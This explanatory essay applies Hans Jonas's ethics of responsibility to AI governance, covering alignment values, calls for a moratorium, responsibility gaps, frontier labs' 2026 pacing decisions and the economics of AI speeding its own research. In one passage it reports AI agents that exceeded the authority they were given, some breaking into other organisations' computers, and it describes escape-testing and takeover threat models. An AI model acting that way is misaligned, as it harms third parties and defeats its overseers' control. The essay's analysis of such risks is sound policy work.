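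Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of the leading scholars of AI governance, had a theory of momentum before he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He based it on military and economic rivalry rather than on Jonas's philosophy.

Jonas's account of dependence could still be useful here. Even if every laboratory agreed to stop developing more powerful models, a bank that had replaced its programmers with an AI model would still need that model. His point that technologies can create new goals also suggests that what people want from AI today is a poor guide to what they will depend on it for later.

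### From one imperative to five values

Computer scientists who try to align AI systems, or make them do what people intend, also have to decide which intentions and values the systems should follow. In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) observe that developers often aim for models that are helpful, harmless and honest, but that these words are hard to apply until someone defines help and harm. They propose five underlying values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth.

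They defend all five by arguing that humanity would die out if it consistently chose the opposite. People cannot survive for long without raising children, and the children cannot manage without other people, an education, and beliefs accurate enough to act on. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to value anything, so they consider it absurd to value extinction. To put the values into practice, they propose that an organisation derive more specific principles from the five, and then rules concrete enough for people to use when they judge a model's answers in training.

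Hou and Green base the first value on Jonas's idea that Kant's ethics assumes human beings exist, so the duty to keep them in existence comes before every other duty. For the second value, they turn mainly to Confucius, Aristotle and the religious traditions.

Like Jonas's axiom about purpose, the framework's starting point is weak because a person can reject it without contradicting herself. The framework's values can also conflict. A biologist may ask a model a genuine question about how a virus spreads, and the answer may help her, or it may help somebody else start an epidemic. Hou and Green say that survival must come before flourishing, which suggests what to do in extreme cases, but most real requests carry only a slight risk.

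They also leave out the condition that mattered most to Jonas, that the life people preserve should be "genuine". An AI system that kept everyone fed, educated and correctly informed, but made all the important decisions itself, might satisfy the five values, at least as minimum requirements for survival. Jonas would have rejected such a system, because people who never decide anything important gradually lose the capacity for responsibility that he most wanted to protect.

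Other works use the imperative more lightly. *AGI* (2023), a paper on artificial general intelligence in education, quotes it second-hand while defining ethics. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) and *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers reacting to AI systems, list Jonas in long bibliographies, which is not evidence that he influenced them. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), an essay on threats to humanity's existence, relies on him more. It uses Jonas to justify a duty to future people and Parfit to reason about that duty. But it misstates one of the assumptions Jonas found in earlier ethics, giving it as the belief that nature is invulnerable rather than the belief that the human good is easy to determine. The mistake matters for AI because some of the hardest questions about AI are about what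 is good for people.

### The case for shutting it down

Henriques makes the fullest use of the heuristics of fear, to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Time*, he wrote that he expected everyone on earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

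Yudkowsky's argument does not require a machine that is conscious or hates people. Henriques illustrates it with a machine that is built to make toothpicks and destroys all the trees on earth to make them. A superhuman system with a badly specified goal might do something similar on a larger scale, and people could not learn from the mistake if it killed them.

Henriques says he is not competent to judge the technical case, so he defends the decision to stop by using Jonas's rule that the bad forecast takes priority. In his view, the fact that AI might destroy humanity is reason enough. He argues that stopping unnecessarily would lose people only some technological progress and commercial competition, whereas if the critics are right and nobody stops, everyone dies and future generations never exist. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat people who fear technology and people who love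 it as equal and opposite camps.

The argument is attractive, but it leaves out some of the harm a halt could do. A long moratorium might delay medicines that would save many lives. More seriously, the plan includes air strikes, and a strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. Either going ahead or enforcing a halt might then endanger everyone, and Jonas's ban on staking humanity gives no guidance in such a case.

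The credibility of the danger also matters. Henriques cites a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that a failure to control AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is better evidence than a bare possibility, because it shows that many specialists take the danger seriously. But only about 17 per cent of the researchers invited replied. A different group of respondents, asked about such an outcome from AI for any reason, gave a median of 5 per cent. The broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one, so the mismatch suggests that the figures are very rough. The survey supports some precaution, but it can't establish how much danger of war a government should accept.

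Henriques accepts Jonas's rule but not Jonas's hope that politics could apply it. He doesn't expect anyone to follow his advice, because he thinks competition between companies and states makes a moratorium almost impossible. He ends by saying that the end of the world is easier to imagine than a brake on capital.

### Steamboats and social care

The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the AI governance researcher Bhargavi Ganesh took a less drastic idea from Jonas. In *Artificial Intelligence and the imperative of responsibility* (Vallor and Ganesh, 2023), whose title echoes that of Jonas's book, they discuss what philosophers call responsibility gaps, where the ordinary conditions for holding someone responsible, such as knowledge and control, seem to be missing. For example, a bank's program may refuse a loan for reasons that neither the bank nor the programmers can fully explain, and the program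 itself cannot be responsible.

Vallor and Ganesh describe responsibility as "a relational practice of social care in the exercise of power", a response to the vulnerability of those whom the power affects, rather than a fact about people to be discovered. On their view, when a new power leaves a gap in responsibility, people have to create new responsible roles to fill it. They use the examples of steamboats, consumer finance and environmental regulation to argue that societies have done this before and that AI is only the latest case.

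The history of American steamboats shows how such roles can come about. Boiler explosions killed about 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Passengers could not judge whether a boiler was safe, and after an accident the owners, engineers and boiler makers could blame one another. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which had federal inspectors test boilers and license engineers and pilots. Congress gave particular people the job of preventing explosions and the authority to do it, without determining who had been responsible before.

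This keeps Jonas's link between responsibility and power over something vulnerable, but it treats responsibility as something people build, whereas Jonas based it on value in nature. That helps public policy, because officials can agree on an inspection system without agreeing on metaphysics. Vallor presented the idea in a talk, *Reconceiving AI Governance as Social Care* (Vallor, 2023), at an international forum on AI cooperation in Hong Kong that December.

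Later work by Ganesh, Daniel Schiff and Stuart Anderson suggests that these roles are hard to fill. In 2025 they published interviews with 22 healthcare practitioners in the United States and Britain who had experience governing AI in radiology. Hospitals differed greatly in money and expertise, and some clinicians had volunteered for the work in organisations where change was difficult. In Jonas's terms, they had accepted responsibility without much power. Care of this kind depends on someone giving the volunteers time and authority.

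*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, takes a second approach to AI as care. It draws instead on the American political theorist Joan Tronto and proposes six principles for AI alignment, the first of which is attentiveness to what different people need. It concerns people and AI systems that must live alongside one another despite seeing things differently. Tronto's approach avoids Apel's objection to Jonas's model of the parent, because people who receive care help judge whether it is good. Future generations cannot do this, so Jonas's model still fits them better.

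Using the word "care" also has risks. University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) warns against letting the AI industry take over the language of care without public discussion, and asks for rules based on what caregiving actually involves. The warning applies equally to a company that claims to care for humanity's future. The claim does not show who in the company must act on it, or what happens to them if they don't.

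### Can an ethics of slow harm keep up with software?

Jonas was thinking mainly of slow, cumulative harm. His appeal to ignorance is rather weak for many AI products, because engineers can test a new version on a few users and withdraw it the same day if it fails.

An AI company cannot always undo a release. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies. It also cannot undo the habits people have formed. Suppose a government office lets a program sort applications, then recommend decisions, and finally make them. Each step saves time, and the program may even make fewer mistakes than the staff did. Twenty years later, nobody in the office knows how to judge an application, though no minister proposed this. Jonas's account of unplanned drift fits this kind of harm very well. In "Gradual Disempowerment"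 (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies, in which institutions that need people less also respond less to their wishes.

In 1987 Jonas proposed a long moratorium on each dangerous new technology until the legislature allowed it. This proposal is harder to adapt to AI. An AI company may release several models in the time a parliament takes to pass one law, and it is unclear whether each would count as a new technology. The legislature could instead set a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, and require permission above it. But it would have to revise the threshold often, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

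The steamboat precedent has the same difficulty. Congress took 36 years after the first of those explosions to pass an effective law. It could wait because the explosions were local and visible, and each killed a limited number of people. If Yudkowsky is right about superhuman AI, there would be no chance to learn from a first accident. Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity suits such a danger whether it is fast or slow, but institutions that learn from accidents are not equipped for it.

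### When a machine pursues an end nobody chose

Jonas's distinction between using feedback and having needs can hold even for very capable machines, though AI agents may make his view of machines seem out of date. These agents can carry out a task over many steps without instructions for each one. They may break a task into smaller goals, try something, detect that it has failed and try something else. Jonas would have recognised feedback in all of this, and none of it shows that an agent has needs or cares whether it succeeds.

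AI systems could be dangerous even if they have no purposes of their own. A torpedo without desires can still sink the wrong ship, and the toothpick machine would be just as destructive if it had no interest in toothpicks. People who argue over whether AI systems really have purposes may therefore miss the question that matters most for safety, which is how the systems behave.

Machines that learn pose a larger problem for Jonas's distinction. He assumed that a machine's purpose belongs to its maker or its user. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that engineers often do not fully specify what a learning system should do. The system reaches its goals without explicit instructions, so its makers are less certain what it will produce. It may steer steadily towards a result that neither its makers nor its users wanted. That result is not anyone's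 purpose, and on Jonas's view it is not the machine's either. He had no category for this case, which is the one that people who work on AI alignment fear.

His view at least leaves responsibility with human beings. Porter and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. They distinguish four meanings of responsibility, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causing something, having a role with duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. In their hypothetical example, a crewless ship steered by AI collides with an ordinary ship and people die. The AI system may have caused the collision, but only people and institutions can have had a duty to prevent it or deserve blame for it. Someone can also have a duty that nobody could perform, as when a company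 expects the person in a self-driving car to take over instantly.

### Too vague, or too strict

This sorting shows how little Jonas said about who must do what. He wrote about what "we" owe the future, and an engineer who fully agrees with him still does not know whether she should refuse an assignment, report a fault or simply test more thoroughly. Theis's complaint that Jonas never defined "genuine" human life also matters more for AI than it did for soil or fisheries. Nobody needs a definition to see that famine is bad, but it is much less clear what to think of a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening and is happier for it. Jonas's imperative might count against the chatbot if it gradually made him unable to deal with other people, but the useful question is then whether it has that effect, and researchers can study that without the imperative.

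Other critics think precaution is too strict. According to Henriques, an essay on technophobia by the French philosopher Gérard Lebrun gave Jonas a lasting reputation in Brazil as an enemy of technology. Henriques thinks this is unfair, because Jonas wanted responsible development and did not condemn technology as a whole. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that governments should normally let people try new technologies and deal with problems as they arise, because policies based on worst-case scenarios also prevent the best outcomes. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), listing the precautionary principle as an enemy and claiming that slowing AI will cause deaths. Neither was writing specifically about Jonas, but both objections apply to anyone who uses his work to justify a halt.

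Thierer's approach works well when a mistake is small enough to correct, but Jonas's ban was not meant for such cases. The ban would not stop a hospital from using a program that looks for tumours in scans. Andreessen is right that delay can cause deaths, but it does not follow that every risk is worth taking to avoid delay.

General-purpose AI makes it harder to separate the two kinds of case. A ban on mirror bacteria doesn't affect antibiotics, which are a different product, but the same AI model might help one chemist design a medicine and another design a poison. Banning the model would therefore prevent both uses. A government could limit the loss by allowing existing models and stopping only more powerful ones, as the 2023 letter proposed. The hospital could then keep its program, though patients would lose any treatments a better model might have found. Jonas thought people could do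 without such improvements if humanity's existence was at stake, but someone with an incurable disease might reasonably ask how sure he was of that danger.

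## Is AI development escaping the control of those who build it?

By the end of 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models were saying publicly that development was going too fast, and their models were already doing part of the development work. Jonas would have recognised much of this as the technological momentum he described. But two of those companies delayed training or held back a model that year, so they had not lost control altogether.

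### Four claims to check

Jonas never turned his account of technological momentum into a test. The one used here is a reconstruction from his argument, applied to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building them. If he was right about technologies of this kind, four things should be true:

1. The work has no natural stopping point. A leading developer who named a level of capability that would be enough would count against this.
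2. Rivalry overrides what the makers say they want. A company that slowed down alone, at a real cost to itself, would count against it.
3. The technology takes part in its own advance. This would be false if AI contributed little to AI research, or if its help did not make the research faster.
4. Later steps are less free than earlier ones. This would be false if companies and governments could hold AI back as easily now as they could a few years ago.

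An enterprise can be endless and still be under control, as medical research is. Rivalry and shrinking freedom are more relevant to control because they affect whether people can act on a decision to slow down.

### Does anyone plan to stop?

Jonas thought the hope of an ever better life kept people developing technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a good example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Such hopes give developers no final model to stop at, because a model that helps to cure one disease leaves others to work on. Amodei argued in the essay for slowing down, but he also said that progress would "still seem fast." That November, in *We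 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable."

OpenAI came closer to naming a limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped to write it, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it built a model beyond an agreed threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can reliably monitor what the model does.

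These limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, so they would control the speed of development without ending it. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. That is at least a condition for stopping, but for now each company would judge for itself whether it had been met.

Companies would also need to agree on how to measure a model's capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a tenth has a perplexity of 10. But developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model much more useful without improving its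 predictions. A limit on perplexity alone would not restrict those gains.

Investors also expect new models to keep coming, since they are mostly paying for a share in future growth. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

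Development could still slow for lack of electricity, chips or money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as possible constraints on the growth of computing power. But a company that stopped because it ran out of electricity would not show that it could choose to stop.

### Do rivals keep companies going?

Anthropic changed its main safety policy partly because of its rivals. In 2023 it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases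 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay as long as it needs to match them. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, which is where Jonas would expect competition to do the most harm.

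Rivalry was only one reason for the change. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Even a company with no competitors would have had trouble interpreting those tests. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some safeguards in its old policy might be impossible without help from governments and other companies.

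In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government for help with an international effort to develop the technical and legal means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives an early count of the signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison later put it at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who would both gain by cooperating each have a reason not to.

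Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Governments would then try to coordinate with China and other countries. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too.

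They may not have meant it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote the essay. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports critics' worry that tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards. A leading company could also gain if everyone slowed down together, because it would stay in front. Essays are weaker evidence of what the companies want than decisions that require them to give something up. If they do not want to slow down, rivalry is not overriding their wishes.

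During 2026, AI agents at more than one company exceeded the authority people had given them, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

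After pausing training in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. Before resuming on 1 October, it also barred internet access during the training of its frontier models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei said it would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had caused the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not gone well enough by January. He called six weeks "substantial" for the industry because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

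These decisions are evidence against a strong version of the claim about rivalry, because each company slowed down without first getting its competitors to do the same. OpenAI said that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". But neither delay was long enough to show that a company would accept falling well behind. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay, since its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though the rise may have had other causes. OpenAI also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. Rivalry therefore seems to limit how long a company will wait, even if it does not prevent waiting.

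Competition can also encourage caution, and Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but public records partly support it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first one. But Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause, which shows that a rival's pace can undo such gains. Amodei also admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over others but makes the whole field go faster.

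### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Jonas thought that scientists and engineers kept supplying each other with new discoveries and new instruments. In AI research, the models that engineers build now also do some of the engineers' work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that within four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

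The value of this help is harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates. Favaro and Clark found that the amount of code each engineer merged into the shared program per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity in its report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. The largest figure is for lines of code, which is probably the worst measure of progress, since an engineer can produce more code without making a better model. The others are people's own estimates, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

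Anthropic let METR's researchers see its internal data and interview its staff. In November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. AI companies had also been adding staff and computer chips, so this does not mean that AI could have kept up the pace by itself.

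Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI's help would be enough to keep speeding up progress without more people or computing power. In their basic model, researchers improve algorithms, the methods for training and running AI. Better algorithms produce more capable AI for the same computing power, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements. The result depends on three numbers:

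- *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements. If algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, that rate changes by *a* per cent, even without better AI to help.
- *b* is the percentage rise in AI capabilities when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.
- *c* is the percentage rise in the rate of improvement when AI capabilities rise by 1 per cent.

Progress becomes self-sustaining in its acceleration if:

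a + (b × c) > 1

Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. Algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year unless the company adds people or computing power. If AI becomes a much better researcher and *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 1.4) = 1.1, and progress accelerates on its own. These numbers are invented, but they show why AI can be very useful in research without causing runaway progress.

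To apply the idea, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models. They calculated that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated the gain since companies introduced coding agents at 9 per cent per point, which was too low to meet the condition. But the figure had been rising, and they did not rule out that it would pass 15 per cent soon. Their estimate uses reported gains in engineers' productivity, so the true figure is lower if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them.

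A shortage of computing power might slow AI research even if AI systems become very capable researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work, and only 10 per cent for the final training of models. An AI agent might design ten experiments in the time a person takes to design one, but the company would still need enough chips to run them. The need for human judgement could also slow progress if AI remains poor at choosing which problems are worth studying. And AI might become very good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other jobs, so fast progress inside a laboratory might not bring equally fast change outside it.

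The companies can also delay using a new model in research. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. If each new model takes a year to develop, a 14-day wait makes little difference, and a 90-day wait makes each round about 25% longer. But if AI cut the time to one month, a 14-day wait would make each round nearly 50% longer, and a 90-day wait would make it four times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is when people would need it most.

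Jonas's claim that technology takes part in its own advance fits AI well. This does not mean that AI has taken over its own development, since people still decide whether to use its help. But a company that waits 90 days may fall behind one that does not, so Amodei wants the waiting period to apply to everyone.

### Are the makers less free to stop than before?

Amodei's own career illustrates what Jonas meant by being free at the first step. He writes that by 2016 he was already troubled by whether to work on AI at all. He could have returned to biology, where he began his career, without much effect on anyone else. Ten years later he runs a public company and thinks stopping AI development is infeasible.

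He also says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The two statements are compatible if he means that one company can stop but cannot make the others stop. In any case, only the word "infeasible" suggests a loss of control. He also calls a halt "undesirable", because he expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and people who continue because they think it best are not being compelled.

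Customers make it harder to withdraw a product than to delay the next one. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, has agreed to give Claude to more than 276,000 employees. If Anthropic delays its next model, they can go on using the present one, but withdrawing that model after they had come to rely on it would be much more disruptive. So far, then, dependence on AI has not prevented a pause in training.

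The leading companies held back more often in the second half of 2026 than they had before. In 2023, none of them took up the call for a six-month pause. But this change does not show that stopping had become easier, because by 2026 they also had more to fear from their own models. A company giving up a large advantage for a long time would be a better sign that it was free to stop, and a six-week delay is too short to tell.

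### What could governments do?

In 2026 the American government stopped companies from offering some of their best models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6's full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Officials had found that GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

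This is stronger evidence against lost control than a voluntary pause, because it did not depend on the companies' willingness. It also shows that a government can act within weeks if it already has the legal power. But restricting who may use a model does not necessarily limit how quickly a company develops the next one, since the company can go on training models that the public is not allowed to use.

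New laws take longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Still, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act places similar duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require them to withdraw a model from the European market. The Act has less effect on a model that an American company uses only in its own research, where AI is helping to build more AI.

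The leaders of the two strongest AI powers have shown little enthusiasm for slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins." The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Both reactions are understandable if each government fears that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead.

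In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that, according to Amodei, recommends steps like his proposal for outside evaluators. The White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits the pace of development, but an agreement that did would require reliable information about what each side was doing.

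In November, Amodei proposed a law that would go much further. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones. The law would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up. In 1987, Jonas proposed forbidding certain technologies until a legislature allowed them. Amodei's proposal is similar, except that officials would decide about each model under general rules. If it passed, the law would be a real form of power over power, but in late 2026 it was still only a proposal from the head of one company.

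### Four views of where this leads

"The Future of AI Is Already Written" (2025), by Mechanize founders Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, says that arguments about control misunderstand how technology develops. In their view, people mostly discover technologies when the necessary knowledge becomes available, and have little choice about which ones to develop. As evidence, they cite inventions that different people made independently at about the same time, such as the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the same day in 1876. They conclude that someone will fully automate human work because doing so will be so valuable, and that people can decide only whether to speed this up.

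Their company makes simulated workplaces in which developers train AI agents, so it profits from the future they call inevitable. That does not make them wrong, and the small gaps between American AI companies support part of their case, because if one company gave up, another would probably reach the same capabilities within months. But simultaneous inventions are better evidence about whether somebody will make a discovery than about how fast people must develop it or what they must allow. Building a frontier model also takes far more money and equipment than Bell or Gray needed, so governments have only a few companies to control. If governments required a five-year delay, people would have five more years to prepare, even if someone eventually built the same machine.

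Katja Grace's 2022 essay, which listed cases of technological restraint, also argued against this kind of fatalism. At the time, few people concerned about AI risk were seriously considering a slowdown. She thought most had dismissed the idea too quickly, since a slowdown did not require a world government or a ban on all research. Researchers could decline dangerous projects, companies could agree on standards, and governments could regulate. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race. A country usually wants to win an arms race, but if the winner is likely to destroy itself along with everyone else, a country may be better off not racing even if its rival does.

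That last argument depends on how likely disaster is. A government that thinks AI has a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity may still fear a rival's victory more, but it would find the race much less attractive at 50 per cent. Events since 2022 have supported Grace's claim that people could take slowing down seriously, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now call for it. Rival countries have not shown that they can agree on it. Amodei's aim is also more limited than a halt, because he wants the United States and its allies to slow down while staying ahead of China.

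Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that control will disappear so suddenly. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. A model may pass a medical examination long before hospitals have learned to use it safely, changed their procedures, trained their staff and decided who is liable for mistakes. At each stage people can refuse the technology or change how they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer making society resilient to drastically restricting AI development.

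Some evidence supports their view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. This suggests that most of the economy does not yet depend on AI. But slow adoption elsewhere does not limit what happens inside an AI company, where staff adopt new models quickly and use them to build the next ones. A single very capable model could also do serious damage before most firms have found a use for it.

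In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues accept that change may be gradual but still find it worrying, because institutions could stop needing people even if no AI system rebelled. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, work and military service has good reason to keep them reasonably satisfied. If machines did the work and fought the wars, and their owners paid the taxes, the government would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. Similarly, governments that can live on oil revenue often take less notice of their citizens.

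Kulveit and colleagues also think that if people lose power in one part of society, they could find it harder to keep power in another. People with less economic power would have less influence over politics, and politicians would then be less likely to pass laws that protect people's economic power.

The process is less automatic than it may sound. Retired people do little paid work, but in democracies they vote, and governments take their wishes seriously. If citizens kept their political rights and owned a share of what the machines produced, they might keep their influence without working. They would need to secure those rights while governments still depended on them. The proposals by Amodei and OpenAI do not address this. Testing, monitoring and slower training might keep every AI model under the control of the company that made it, but most people could still lose their say in how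 companies and governments used those models.
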